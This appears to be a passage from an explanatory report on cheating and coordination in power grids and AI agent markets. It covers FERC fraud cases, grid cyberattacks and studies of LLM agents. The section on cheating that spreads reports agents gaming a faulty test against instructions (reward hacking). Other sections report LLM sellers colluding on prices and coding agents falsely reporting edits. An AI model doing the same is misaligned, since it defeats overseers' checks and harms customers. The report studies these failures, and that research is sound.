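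On 17 April 2026 Spain's competition regulator, the CNMC, opened proceedings against Red Eléctrica and 19 against power plants, including some owned by Endesa, Iberdrola, Naturgy and Repsol, according to Ara's *Competition points to Red Eléctrica for its role during the blackout* (2026). When it opened more proceedings a week later, the CNMC (2026) said it had found signs of long-lasting breaches, but that the cases did not in themselves attribute the blackout to anyone. *Spain's competition regulator denounces Red Eléctrica for coordination failures* (González, 2026) reports that in October the regulator criticised Red Eléctrica's coordination and warned that nobody had ever fully tested the process for restoring power.

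By early December 2026 the CNMC had worked out its first proposed fines. They are for minor infringements, with a maximum of €600,000, according to Qué!'s *La CNMC prepara las primeras multas por el apagón* (2026). PJM's charges for two days of missing power, even after the settlement, were about two thousand times that maximum in dollars. Larger Spanish fines may follow, since El Español's *La CNMC ya tiene cuantificadas las primeras sanciones por el apagón* (2026) reports three very serious cases, including cases against Iberdrola and Red Eléctrica's parent company. The regulator expects to close about fifty cases in March 2027 and is leaving Red Eléctrica's until last, according to Qué!'s *Las multas de la CNMC por el gran apagón eléctrico* (2026).

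## How have grid participants cheated or been hijacked, and what caught it?

The wrong settings at the Spanish plants may only have been careless mistakes. In the United States, some companies have misled grid operators for money, and the energy regulator, FERC, describes how in its orders. In three of the four cases below, they were caught by market monitors, whose job is to watch a grid operator's market for manipulation. JPMorgan and the two paper mills settled without admitting or denying wrongdoing.

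| Company | What it claimed | What the operator checked | What exposed it | When | Penalty and repayment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rumford Paper | It was using less grid power than usual | Meter readings | Market monitors | July 2007 to February 2008 | $10m and $2.8m |
| Lincoln Paper | The same | Meter readings | Market monitors | July 2007 to February 2008 | $5m and $0.4m |
| JPMorgan | Its plants were worth running at market prices | Whether its offers were within set limits | Market monitors | Two periods between September 2010 and November 2012 | $285m and $125m |
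| Ketchup Caddy and its co-owner | Its customers would use less power in an emergency | Customer data and tests done on paper | An anonymous tip | June 2019 to October 2021 | $26.5m and $0.5m |

### Paying for a cut that never happened

When power is scarce, paying a factory to use less can be cheaper than starting another plant. This is called demand response. The operator can measure how much power the factory used, but it also needs to know how much the factory would have used without the payment. It estimates this from earlier meter readings and calls the estimate the baseline. The factory then receives

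payment = price × (baseline − metered use)

Suppose a paper mill has its own generator and normally draws 10 MW from the grid. During the five working days when the operator sets the baseline, the mill turns its generator down and draws 15 MW. It then goes back to 10 MW and appears to have cut its use by 5 MW. At $60 per megawatt-hour for 11 hours a day, it earns $3,300 a day without reducing its normal use. If grid power costs the mill $20 per megawatt-hour more than its own, raising the baseline costs $5,500, which the mill earns back in two days.

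Rumford Paper, a mill in Maine, did this on a larger scale. Its consultants, Competitive Energy Services, advised it to turn its generator down by 30 to 40 MW during the day while the grid operator, ISO New England, set the baseline, according to FERC's *Order Assessing Civil Penalty* (2013) against the consultants. The extra grid power cost about $120,000. The operator paid $36,193 for the mill's first day in the programme and more than $3.3 million in total, which the mill shared with the consultants and a middleman.

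The operator updated the baseline with each day's meter reading, except on days when it had accepted an offer to cut. Counting those days would have lowered the baseline of a factory that really used less, so it would have earned less the next time. Rumford offered a cut almost every working day at $50 per megawatt-hour, the lowest price allowed. Market prices were higher, so the operator nearly always accepted, and the baseline hardly moved toward Rumford's real usage.

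The meters worked properly throughout and measured how much power the mill took from the grid, but the operator didn't know that the mill had turned its generator down to take more. After a generator breakdown that November, the operator even advised the consultants to go back to the July baseline.

Lincoln Paper, a mill also in Maine, inflated its baseline by about 3 MW, according to FERC's *Order Assessing Civil Penalty* (2013). Lincoln argued that no rule specified how to run its generator while the operator set the baseline. FERC replied that the mill only had to operate as usual, and that fraud doesn't require breaking a specific rule. Lincoln's better argument was that its generator was already reducing its need for grid power, so the true baseline was its use with the generator off. But Lincoln would have run the generator anyway because its own power was cheaper, so the payments didn't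 reduce its demand on the grid any further.

In February 2008 the operator raised the minimum offer from $50 to $121 and linked it to fuel prices. Offers would fail on more days, and baselines would update. The operator accepted no more offers from Lincoln after that. But the change also shut out any honest factory willing to cut its power use for less than $121.

A longer baseline period wouldn't have been enough. In the example above, a baseline of 60 working days would raise the cost of cheating to $66,000, which the mill would still earn back in 20 days. Readings from before the mill heard about the programme would be much harder to manipulate, though they would be unfair to a mill that had since expanded.

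### Customers who didn't know they had enrolled

MISO, the grid operator for much of the central United States, pays large electricity users to be ready to cut their use in an emergency. Ketchup Caddy, a company Philip Mango originally set up to sell a car accessory, registered customers with MISO without their knowledge, whereas the paper mills had agreed to take part.

According to FERC's *Order Assessing Civil Penalties* (2024), Mango's business partner wrote a program that copied customers' data from the website of Ameren Illinois, a power company. Mango picked customers from the data and offered their capacity in MISO's annual auction. He later testified that he had never contacted any of them.

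MISO wanted evidence that each customer could cut its use, but accepted a "mock test" in which nobody switched anything off. The partner searched each customer's records for an hour or two when its use happened to fall, and Mango submitted graphs of those drops as evidence of what the customer could cut in an emergency. MISO rejected some customers because another company had already registered them, but approved many others. Ketchup Caddy sold 211 MW of capacity in 2019, 303 MW in 2020 and 372 MW in 2021.

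MISO was paying the company to be ready to cut power use, so meter readings couldn't disprove the company's claim until MISO asked for a cut. S&P Global reports that FERC's staff began investigating in April 2021, after MISO forwarded an anonymous tip. MISO kept paying the company until October.

Together, the two partners made just over $1 million. FERC's staff estimated that other suppliers lost $17.6 million because the fake capacity lowered the auction price. Buyers paid less, so they had little reason to look for the fraud. But in an emergency MISO would have been counting on 372 MW that nobody had agreed to provide. In January 2025 FERC approved a settlement with another company, Voltus, and its former chief executive after investigating the same practice (FERC's *Order Approving Stipulation and Consent Agreement* (2025)).

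### Offers designed to collect side payments

JPMorgan's energy subsidiary controlled power plants, including old gas plants in Southern California that usually cost too much to run at market prices. It made them profitable through the side payments that grid operators use to cover the losses of plants they have scheduled. California's operator based these payments on the plant's offer price, which could be up to twice the estimated cost of running at the plant's lowest output. The rule was not incentive-compatible, because owners could earn more by overstating their costs.

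Suppose a plant can run at 100 MW or 200 MW. JPMorgan asks $90 per megawatt-hour for the first 100 MW, twice what it costs to produce, and offers to pay the grid operator $30 per megawatt-hour to take the rest. At full output, the plant appears to cost $9,000 − $3,000 = $6,000 an hour, or $30 per megawatt-hour. This is about the market price, so the operator's software schedules the plant for the next day. That day, JPMorgan raises its price for the second 100 MW to slightly above the market price, and the operator tells the plant to run at its minimum of 100 MW. The operator then has to pay at least $90 per megawatt-hour for the expensive half without getting the discounted half.

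The plant sizes are invented, but the prices come from FERC's *Order Approving Stipulation and Consent Agreement* (2013) with JPMorgan, which describes 12 such strategies. On 22 September 2010, one plant lost $34,605 at market prices but received $159,987 in side payments, for a profit of $125,382.

In another strategy, JPMorgan exploited the time a plant needs to shut down. It made low offers for the last hours of one day and, once the operator had accepted them, asked $999 per megawatt-hour for the first two hours of the next. The plants couldn't stop at midnight, so the operator paid $999 for power with a market price of about $12.

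JPMorgan also lied about the minimum running time of a plant in Michigan. After winning a four-hour slot with MISO, it raised the minimum from 4 hours to 20. This would have brought in about $2.5 million for $123,000 worth of gas, but a person at MISO overrode the software.

California ISO's *ISO declares FERC-ordered settlement with JPMorgan vindication for California ratepayers* (2013) credits the operator's own market monitoring with catching the bids. The monitors did report the bids to FERC, but stopping one strategy didn't keep JPMorgan from starting another, and it began ten of its 12 strategies while FERC was already investigating. The two operators requested five urgent rule changes in 2011 and 2012 to block its bids. When California's monitors asked JPMorgan why it made the bids, its staff didn't mention the side payments.

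The company forecast internally that its Californian plants would make $1.5 billion to $2 billion in profit by the end of 2018 if the first strategy kept working. It eventually paid $410 million, at most 27% of the forecast profit.

### What meters and audits can catch

Metering is a good way to catch a plant that can't produce what its owner promised, provided the grid operator asks for the power. FERC's list of penalties includes a 2023 case against AES, which had registered several Californian plants for more power than they could produce. The main evidence was that the plants consistently fell short of the registered figure over two years.

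Claims about what would have happened otherwise are much harder to check. In April 2026 FERC ordered American Efficient and related companies to pay a $722 million penalty and repay about $410 million. It found that they had collected payments for a supposed energy-saving project that hadn't reduced energy use. When FERC settled with Rumford, it acknowledged that "even rigorous measurement and verification programs may not stop deceptive conduct" (FERC's *Order Approving Stipulation and Consent Agreement* (2013)).

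Unannounced tests would help catch this kind of cheating. If MISO had asked Ketchup Caddy's customers for a real cut, they wouldn't have understood the request. With the paper mills, the operator would have had to compare power use just before and just after the request, because a mill would pass against its inflated baseline without doing anything. But a test interrupts production, which is expensive for honest factories and may discourage them from joining.

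Fines deter cheating only if the cheater can pay them. Rumford was bankrupt by the time it settled, so FERC accepted about $3 million to cover both the repayment and the $10 million penalty. That was only $200,000 more than the mill had received. If a mill expected to pay only $3 million when caught, cheating would be worthwhile unless the chance of being caught was above about 90%, after counting the $120,000 spent on inflating the baseline. If it expected to pay the full repayment and penalty, the threshold would be about 21%.

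Lincoln also went bankrupt. FERC's *Order Approving Stipulation and Consent Agreement* (2016) left the $5 million penalty as a low-ranking claim on its remaining assets. According to the Portland Press Herald's *Long-running dispute over regional energy market settled* (2020), FERC had fined Rumford's consultants $7.5 million, but they and their managing member agreed in 2020, 13 years after the scheme began, to pay $1,475,000 over seven years.

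An operator can withhold future payments from a company it has caught, but it may struggle to recover money the company has already spent. Holding a deposit from the start avoids this problem. Ketchup Caddy had to provide a letter of credit for nearly $230,000 before it could sell capacity, but it made several times that amount.

### Connection requests for plants that may never exist

A developer can also hoard grid capacity by applying to connect plants it may never build. Before a new plant can connect, engineers work out whether the existing lines can carry its power and what upgrades they need. If requests are handled first come, first served, an early request reserves spare capacity, and later applicants may have to pay for new lines.

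Suppose a line has room for 300 MW. A developer plans one 100 MW solar farm but hasn't chosen a site, so it files requests for three. The owner of a fourth project, which is ready to build, gives up when the engineers say it needs a new line costing $40 million. The developer then withdraws two requests, leaving 200 MW of the line unused. If other projects are still waiting, the engineers have to redo their studies, and the new costs may cause more withdrawals.

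FERC's Order No. 2023 replaced this system with "first ready, first served". Engineers study requests in groups, and developers must pay deposits and show that they have the right to use the land. They can also face penalties for withdrawing.

Withdrawal penalties deter extra requests more than refundable deposits do. Suppose a place in the queue is worth $5 million to a developer who uses it, but an extra request has only a 10% chance of being useful, so it is worth $500,000 on average. A refundable deposit of $1 million, held for a year at 5% interest, costs the developer only $50,000, so it still files. A $600,000 withdrawal penalty, which it would have to pay nine times out of ten, costs $540,000 on average, which is more than the request is worth.

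Deposits also screen developers by whether they have money, not whether they are ready to build. They may shut out a small company with a serious project while a large one can still afford several speculative requests. A shorter queue therefore wouldn't prove that the reform had removed the right projects.

Data centres create a similar problem on the demand side. A company that wants to build one can ask several utilities for power and choose whichever can connect it first. If three utilities each plan for the same 500 MW data centre, together they plan for 1,000 MW that nobody will use. The new rules for power plants don't prevent this, because they don't cover requests to take power from the grid. Utilities could require deposits from data centres too, but they would also need to compare their lists of requests to find the duplicates.

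### Hijacked appliances

An attacker can use the grid without a place in the queue by hijacking devices that are already connected. Many air conditioners, heaters and car chargers take instructions over the internet, and switching on enough of them at once has the same effect on frequency as losing a power plant.

An attacker would have to switch on 500,000 hijacked 2-kilowatt heaters at once to match the loss of a 1,000-megawatt plant. Soltan and colleagues simulated this kind of attack in 2018 and concluded that it could cause blackouts. Huang and colleagues replied in 2019 that existing protections would limit the damage.

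The grid's automatic reserves respond to a falling frequency whether the cause is a lost generator or half a million heaters switching on. To use up continental Europe's 3,000 MW reserve, an attacker would need to switch on 1.5 million heaters that weren't already running. If the frequency kept falling, relays would disconnect blocks of customers, including any hijacked heaters in those blocks.

This makes a complete blackout less likely, but an attacker who forces the relays to cut off a city still does a lot of harm. The attacker can also attack when the grid is weak, or switch the heaters off again once the plants have increased their output.

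### The attack on Polish wind and solar farms

On 29 December 2025, during cold weather and snowstorms, attackers broke into the control systems of at least 30 wind and solar farms in Poland. They also attacked a manufacturer and a large plant that supplies heat to nearly half a million customers. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* by CERT Polska, the country's computer emergency response team, compares the attacks to arson because their only purpose was destruction.

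Each farm had a device that let staff connect to its network from the internet with only a password. CERT Polska says companies in the industry often use the same passwords at several sites, so one stolen password could have given access to many of them. Inside the networks, the attackers found equipment that still had the manufacturer's default passwords. They loaded corrupted software onto some controllers, which then restarted endlessly, and deleted the files on others.

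The grid companies lost contact with the farms and could no longer control them remotely, but the farms kept producing power. That was a good default that day, but it would have been a worse one if the grid had had too much power and the operator had needed to shut the farms down. The attackers could have disrupted production too, but CERT Polska cites analyses showing that the grid would have stayed stable even if all 30 farms had stopped.

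Simple precautions worked where companies had taken them. Some of the farms' control computers had passwords that the attackers didn't know, and those computers survived. At the large heating plant, security software detected and blocked the file-destroying program, although intruders had been inside the network months earlier. Some of the farms' controllers could check that new software came from the manufacturer, but nobody had switched this check on. It might not have stopped the attackers anyway, because a flaw made it possible to bypass.

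CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Report of the December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (August 2026) revealed that attackers had also hit a smaller plant, which heats the homes of 50,000 people. They did stop production there, by shutting down a steam turbine and the water treatment system. Staff responded quickly, so the outage was short and nobody lost heating.

The Hacker News (2026) reports that CERT Polska linked the December attacks to Russia's security service, the FSB, while the security companies ESET and Dragos attributed them to a different group. The attackers reached the smaller plant through a private mobile network meant only for approved equipment. Its settings let any device contact any other, so one compromised device was enough to reach the plant's controls. CERT Polska found that the same settings were common on similar networks in Poland.

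## Do LLM agents keep to a coordination protocol?

A car in Dresner and Stone's system can't send a malformed Request unless somebody reprograms it. An LLM agent, however, usually gets a protocol's rules as written instructions, which it can misread, forget or treat as inapplicable. Researchers have begun to measure how often this happens, mostly in simulations and on coding projects.

### Bargaining and bidding under formal rules

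A2A, a standard that Google announced in 2025, lets agents with different owners exchange tasks and offers. It specifies how messages travel but doesn't ensure that a negotiation ends in a sensible deal. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (Albayaydh and Zhao, 2026) adds a layer on top of A2A, with formal rules for bargaining and auctions and a program that checks each message before delivery. If a message breaks a rule, such as by missing a deadline, the program sends it back. If an offer is legal but odd, such as one worse for the sender than its previous offer, the program delivers it with a note.

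In the bargaining test, two agents divided 100 units of each of two goods. A unit of the first good was worth 2 points to one agent and 1 to the other, and the values were reversed for the second good. If each agent takes all of the good it prefers, they get 400 points in total. Splitting both goods evenly looks fair but gives 300, or 75% of the best total. Albayaydh and Zhao ran 30 trials of each set-up with two Llama models. The averages and spreads below cover only the trials that ended in a deal.

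| Model | Set-up | Deals | Average share of best total | Spread (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Free conversation | 27 of 30 | 75.3% | 10.2 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Formal messages | 30 of 30 | 75.8% | 15.2 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Formal messages, checked | 30 of 30 | 78.2% | 8.3 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | Free conversation | 28 of 30 | 76.1% | 9.3 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | Formal messages | 30 of 30 | 83.5% | 6.6 points |
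| Llama 4 Scout | Formal messages, checked | 30 of 30 | 82.8% | 5.8 points |

Agents that bargained with formal messages always reached agreement, but those that conversed freely nearly always did too. When Albayaydh and Zhao read the smaller model's three failures, they found that two were agreements their counting program had missed. With 30 trials, the difference between 28 deals and 30 could easily be chance. Even 30 successes out of 30 are compatible with a true failure rate of nearly 10%, which might be tolerable for dividing goods but not for deciding who uses a crossing.

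Formal messages helped the larger model find better deals, while the smaller one barely beat an even split. The checker nearly halved the spread of the smaller model's results. Albayaydh and Zhao report that it also narrowed the larger model's spread, but the fall from 6.6 points to 5.8 is too small to distinguish from chance. The checker didn't clearly improve the average deal for either model, and it can't stop an agent from putting a misleading argument in a correctly formatted message.

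In another test, three agents bid in a second-price auction, where each bidder's best choice is to bid the item's true value to it. The agent that valued the item most won in all 60 trials. Llama 4 Scout bid its true value of 90 in all 30 of its trials. The smaller model did so in only one of 30, and its winning bids ranged from 75 to 100.

The gap is too large to be chance, but the smaller model's bids averaged only about one point below 90, so this looks more like imprecision than strategy. The errors did no harm because all those bids still won, but similar bids could have lost to closer rivals. An incentive-compatible rule removes the reason to lie, but an agent can still misstate its value by mistake.

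The auction item seems to have been worth 90 every time, so the results are little evidence of how the models would bid at other values. The auctions also tested only two small models from one family, which isn't enough to show how LLMs in general bid. Running 3,000 trials instead of 30 would measure these two models more precisely but would help with neither problem.

The third task largely failed. Three agents had to agree on how to divide five jobs, and each knew only its own costs. One of 24 trials succeeded, with a poor division, before Albayaydh and Zhao used up their daily allowance of model calls. All three had to accept exactly the same division within six rounds, which may have been too strict for a small model. A programming mistake also gave the agents the formal rules in the version meant to be free conversation, so the task can't show whether formal rules help.

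The content of messages matters as well as their format. *Ripple Effect Protocol* (Chopra, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) simulated a supply chain with a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a manufacturer. When customer demand doubled, agents that sent one another their orders and reasons kept ordering too much and then too little for more than ten rounds. When agents also stated how their orders would change if demand or capacity changed, orders settled within three or four rounds, and the total cost fell from $7,300 to $4,251. The experiments used an old model, Claude 3 Haiku, and only three to five trials per setting. A car's Request similarly gives the manager figures for simulating the car's path rather than an explanation of why the driver is in a hurry.

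### How coding agents claim shared work

Coding agents that work on the same program can easily overwrite one another's changes. A simple way to prevent this is a lock, which gives one agent sole use of something until that agent releases it. Unlike a lease, a basic lock doesn't expire on its own.

Cursor, which makes a coding tool, had agents of equal rank choose their tasks from a shared file, which they were supposed to lock before changing. Lin's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (January 2026) reports that some agents held the lock too long or never released it, and others changed the file without locking it. Even when locking worked, 20 agents slowed to the output of two or three because most were waiting. More detailed instructions didn't help, according to Lin's *Towards self-driving codebases*.

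Cursor then replaced the locks with the drone discovery service's method, which rejects any change based on out-of-date information. This got rid of forgotten locks, but the agents began to avoid difficult tasks and made small, safe changes instead. They seldom clashed and made little progress.

The final design took most of the coordination away from the agents doing the work. Planner agents hand out tasks, and each worker completes its task on its own copy of the code without talking to other workers. The system ran several hundred agents for a week and made up to about 1,000 changes an hour. Cursor had also tried having one agent check and combine all the work, but removed it because hundreds of workers were queuing for its approval. Cursor now accepts a small, steady number of errors and suggests fixing them before release. A crossing manager can't accept errors in this way, because nobody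 can undo a collision.

Locks seem to have caused less trouble at Anthropic than at Cursor. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (February 2026) describes how 16 agents wrote a 100,000-line compiler. An agent locked a task by adding a text file named after it to a shared folder. If two agents tried to lock the same task, the version-control program git made the second choose another. Each lock covered one task, while Cursor's covered the whole list, and git settled rival claims without relying on the agents' good behaviour. The two companies also used different models, so it isn't clear which difference mattered most.

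Agents can also divide work by making promises. In *CooperBench*, Khatua, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave pairs of agents 652 tasks in which each agent had to add a feature to the same program. The agents worked on separate copies and could message each other. Pairs using GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded about 25% of the time, roughly half as often as a single agent that added both features. The agents used up to a fifth of their steps for messages, which reduced conflicting edits but didn't significantly improve the success rate.

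Khatua and colleagues reviewed 50 failures by hand and attributed 32% to broken commitments. In one case, an agent promised to add a check at lines 100–104 and later reported adding it, but the combined code didn't contain the check. Its partner couldn't see the first agent's copy of the code, so it couldn't verify the report. In another 42%, an agent had clearly said what it was doing, but its partner carried on as if it hadn't. The remaining 26% came from poor communication, such as unanswered questions.

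These agents shared a goal and had nothing to gain from a false report, so they were faulty rather than selfish. Fines wouldn't have helped, but precise plans did. Edits clashed in 29.4% of cases when an agent's first message contained a plan, compared with 51.5% otherwise. Some successful pairs divided a file by line number, much as drone operators divide the air into blocks. In a small test with 46 tasks, adding agents lowered the success rate from 68.6% with two to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. The models tested are now more than a year old, and newer ones may keep their promises better.

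### Speed and collusion in simulated markets

When agents work for different owners, they also have reasons to compete. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), a study by Microsoft researchers, simulated a market in which agents for 100 customers ordered meals from agents for 300 restaurants. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result for customers when the search showed them only the three best matches. With a more realistic search, returning 100 restaurants instead of three reduced the customers' total benefit by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 (set to minimal reasoning) and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4.

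All the models strongly favoured the first offer they received, so replying fast was 10 to 30 times as advantageous as making a better offer. The market ended up with something close to first come, first served, though nobody had told the customers' agents to use it. Restaurants in such a market would have more reason to speed up their replies than to improve their food. The market could collect offers for a few seconds and deliver them together, as the auction at a crossing does with bids, but an agent might then favour whichever offer is at the top of the list.

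Sellers can also agree to keep prices high. *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions*, a 2025 study, put five LLM buyers and five LLM sellers in a market for 30 rounds. The sellers colluded significantly more when they could message one another, and they colluded sooner and more strongly under pressure to make a profit. Groups that mixed different models did not always collude less.

Banning messages between sellers may not be enough, because prices can carry the same information. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) simulated a market for identical goods in which the cheapest seller gets every customer. In theory, the sellers undercut each other until the price is close to cost, and most ordinary pricing programs eventually reach that price. LLM agents competing against copies of themselves kept prices high when they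 saw the full price history, including their rival's prices, and set a new price every round. When they worked from summaries and updated their pricing only every 25 rounds, prices fell towards cost.

A regulator therefore can't tell from the model and its instructions alone whether an agent will keep prices high, as Bichler and colleagues point out. If a manager publishes every bid, participants can check that it is following its own rules, but their agents can use the same history to sustain high prices.

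The evidence from electricity markets comes from simpler learning programs, not LLMs. In *AI agents in Algorithmic Electricity Markets*, simulated power companies learned to keep prices above the competitive level without being told to collude, particularly when power lines were full. A full line can't carry more power from cheaper plants elsewhere, so local companies have fewer rivals. The researchers call this an alarm bell, not a conclusive result.

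### Cheating that spreads

Agents can learn to cheat from one another. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. The agents had to solve programming problems in which one test expected a wrong answer, so every correct program failed it. Their instructions were not to bypass the tests or write code for particular test inputs, and to stop and explain if the task was impossible. Some agents cheated anyway by writing code that gave the wrong answer the test expected.

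Most of the experiments used OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna. Working alone, it cheated 7% of the time. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of which submissions the tests had accepted. 94% of agents cheated when their record showed a teammate's accepted cheat, compared with 4% when it contained only honest work.

Other models differed widely. One accepted cheat in the record raised cheating from 9% to 86% for gpt-4.1, but only from 17% to 58% for gpt-5.6-terra. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. Vaid cites another study in which an older Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model, so the models' ranking may depend on the task.

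When their instructions included a sentence explaining that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests, 30 of 68 agents cheated before they had seen anyone else's work, compared with 4 of 68 without that sentence. The agents seem to have taken a description of how the checking worked as permission to cheat.

Rejecting cheats only partly stopped other agents from copying them. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents that then saw a cheat in the record still copied it, possibly because it was the only code there that passed the faulty test. Reversing an acceptance after an audit cut copying from 96% to 68%. Warnings from honest teammates worked better, but only if they came early. After a warning, 20% of agents cheated if the record didn't show whether the cheat had been accepted, and 82% cheated if it showed that the cheat had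 been accepted.

Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each able to see the work of six neighbours. Vaid set one agent to cheat in every round, and the record did not show whether its work had been accepted. Over four rounds, the share of agents cheating rose from 11% to 30%, but only to 12% when honest agents posted warnings. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

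Agents that had seen a cheat accepted often cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation (70%, compared with 32% of those that hadn't seen one). The difference mostly disappeared when a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes. In the large networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rules on their second problem.

These experiments probably overstate how fast cheating would spread in ordinary work, because no honest program could pass the tests. But a reservation system creates a similar situation whenever demand exceeds supply, since some honest requests have to fail. If a public log shows that an agent got a slot by falsely claiming an emergency, other agents can learn that the lie works and how to word it.

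### Many copies of one model

Protocols that tolerate a limited number of bad participants are safest when participants fail independently. Aiyer and colleagues' backup service, for example, tolerates 10 Byzantine members out of 32. If each member fails 5% of the time, independently of the others, an average of 1.6 are failing at any moment, and the chance of 11 or more failing at once is about one in 4 million.

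If all 32 are copies of one model and fail in the same situations, each still fails 5% of the time and the average number of failures is still 1.6, but one time in 20 all 32 fail together. Testing them one at a time would give 5% in both cases, so it wouldn't reveal the risk of them all failing at once.

Real copies fall between these extremes, because LLM output is partly random and agents have different instructions and information. Carlini saw something close to the worst case when the 16 agents began compiling the Linux kernel. Each agent ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the others' fixes, so 16 agents were no better than one. Carlini solved this by using an existing compiler for most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, so that the agents ran into different bugs even though they were still copies of one model.

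Agents can also fail together because one failure causes others. Among 32 of Vaid's agents, about two would cheat if each worked alone, but about 30 would if they all saw a cheat that had been accepted.

Using several models helps limit how many members share a flaw. If the 32 members are divided equally among four models, a flaw in one model affects eight members, which is within the limit of ten. With three models, it could affect 11 and break the guarantee. But this assumes different models don't share flaws, and models trained on similar text may well share them. Mixing models also did little to stop collusion in some groups of sellers, and Vaid's cheat affected several models. The manager would also have to know which model each agent runs on, and an owner could misstate this.

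### A language model as the manager

A language model can also act as the manager. *LIDSA* (Lakas, Ferrag and Debbah, 2026) simulates a crossing without traffic lights in which a model proposes who goes first and fixed rules carry out the decision. Cars report their route, their priority and whether they prefer to save energy or time. The model receives a description of the front car on each road and assigns each road an instruction to go, give way or share the crossing at reduced speed. A formula converts the instruction into a speed for each car. If two cars on conflicting paths are in the same part of the crossing, a separate safety program slows one of them.

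The model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, took about 1.6 seconds to answer on average. That would be slow for a car already at the line, so the system queries the model when cars are 400 metres away and applies the answer from 200 metres. At 50 kilometres per hour, this gives the model about 14 seconds to answer. The system also stores the model's answers and reuses them in similar situations. In medium traffic, stored answers covered almost 99% of requests, and the system queried the model only about 19 times an hour.

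The table gives the average delay per car in seconds. A program sets the speed advice so that cars reach an imaginary traffic light when it is green.

| Traffic | Fixed lights | Adaptive lights | Reservations | Speed advice | LIDSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 25.1 | 24.1 | 15.1 | 23.8 | 10.5 |
| Medium | 203.7 | 199.2 | 87.2 | 72.9 | 22.2 |
| Heavy | 360.4 | 344.7 | 287.0 | 264.1 | 261.7 |

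LIDSA did best at every traffic level, though in heavy traffic it was only about 1% better than speed advice. It also met delay targets for emergency vehicles and buses only 8% of the time in heavy traffic, about as often as speed advice did.

The comparison with reservations isn't very fair. In this version, cars could request a reservation only from 60 metres away, while LIDSA took cars into account from 400 metres. Dresner and Stone's own simulations had average delays of about a third of a second, with more traffic per lane than the medium level here. So the 87-second delay is probably due more to this version than to reservations in general.

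It is also unclear how much the language model contributes. Its instructions contain a fixed order of precedence, which puts emergency vehicles first, then lets two equally congested roads share the crossing, and settles other conflicts by priority, waiting time and queue length. In a preliminary test, the model applied these rules correctly 99.3% of the time. A short ordinary program could apply them correctly every time, without the model's delay. Lakas and colleagues didn't test LIDSA with such a program in place of the model, so some or all of the improvement may come from the early planning and the speed formula. The model also can't check the priority a car claims, so falsely claiming to be an ambulance works as well as it did under Dresner and Stone's rules.

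The safeguards might not prevent a collision if the model fails to answer. After 30 seconds without an answer, the system tells cars on every road near the crossing to go, whereas a car that gets no answer from Dresner and Stone's manager stops at the line. No such timeout occurred in the tests, but if one did, only the safety program would be left to prevent a collision. That program checks the crossing once a second. A car at 50 kilometres per hour travels almost 14 metres in that time, and the area where paths conflict is 12 metres wide, so a car could drive through it between two checks. Lakas and colleagues report delays, queues and fuel use, but not the number of collisions.

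## How can an agent economy check what its agents claim?

A language model in charge of a crossing can't tell whether a car that claims to be an ambulance is one. A camera might confirm this, but when an agent books freight or sells research from another company's computer, its customers see only its messages. Such an agent makes five kinds of claim, and current standards check some of them much better than others.

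| Claim | Mechanism | What it proves | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who I am | Signed agent card | The holder of a certain key published this description | Who holds the key, and how many other keys they have |
| What I can do | Verifiable credential | An issuer vouched for the agent | Whether the issuer was right, and whether the agent has changed since |
| What I am authorised to do | Signed mandate | A user approved this purchase, or limits that it falls within | Whether the limits match what the user wanted |
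| What I intend | Signed offer or payment | The agent's side has committed itself | What the agent will do where it has signed nothing |
| What I have done | Receipt, rating or hardware attestation | Money moved, somebody left a score, or a certain program ran | Whether the work was any good |

### Signed agent cards

Under A2A, Google's standard for exchanging tasks, each agent publishes a card with its name, web address and skills. Other agents read the card before they have any reason to trust it. AG2's developer guide *Card Signing* warns that anyone who can alter the card in transit can send callers to a different address or remove the login requirement.

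A2A therefore lets the publisher sign the card. The publisher first puts the card into a standard form, so that the same content always produces the same text. The reader puts the card into the same form, fetches the publisher's public key and checks the signature, as the Agentic AI Foundation describes. The check fails if anyone has changed even one letter of the content after signing.

Signing a card and checking the signature are both optional. Even a valid signature doesn't prove that a card is genuine. The signature can include the address of the key used to check it, so an impostor can sign a false card with his own key and direct readers to that key. Readers need a list of signers they accept, and *A2A Protocol 1.0 at the Gateway* notes that operators have to choose these signers themselves. As with vehicle certificates, an attacker who takes over a genuine agent can also use its key.

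### Credentials and hardware attestation

The publisher writes the list of skills on the card, so a signature proves only who made the claims, not whether they are true. Tomašev and colleagues propose adding verifiable credentials, which are signed statements from a third party. For example, a marketplace could sign a statement that an agent has completed 500 sales. The agent stores the statement and shows it to new customers, who can check the signature without contacting the marketplace. They still have to decide whether they trust the marketplace.

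A credential can also become outdated, because an owner can replace the model behind an agent the day after a test and keep the same key. Hardware attestation can reduce this problem. Some processors run a program in a sealed-off area and sign a fingerprint of it, so a customer can check that it is the program the issuer tested. But a tested program can still do bad work, and if the agent sends its questions to a model on another company's servers, the attestation covers only the part that runs on the processor.

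A platform's documentation can overstate what the platform can do without anyone lying. Dey and Viradecha (2026), in *Infrastructure for the Agentic Web*, audited Agentverse, a platform with over 36,000 registered agents. Its documentation listed about 204 functions for developers, of which 29 worked with the standard access token, 15 needed something more, and others were not yet in service. They also consider it an open problem whether an Agentverse agent could prove its identity and record on Amazon's platform.

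### A ticket purchase from request to payment

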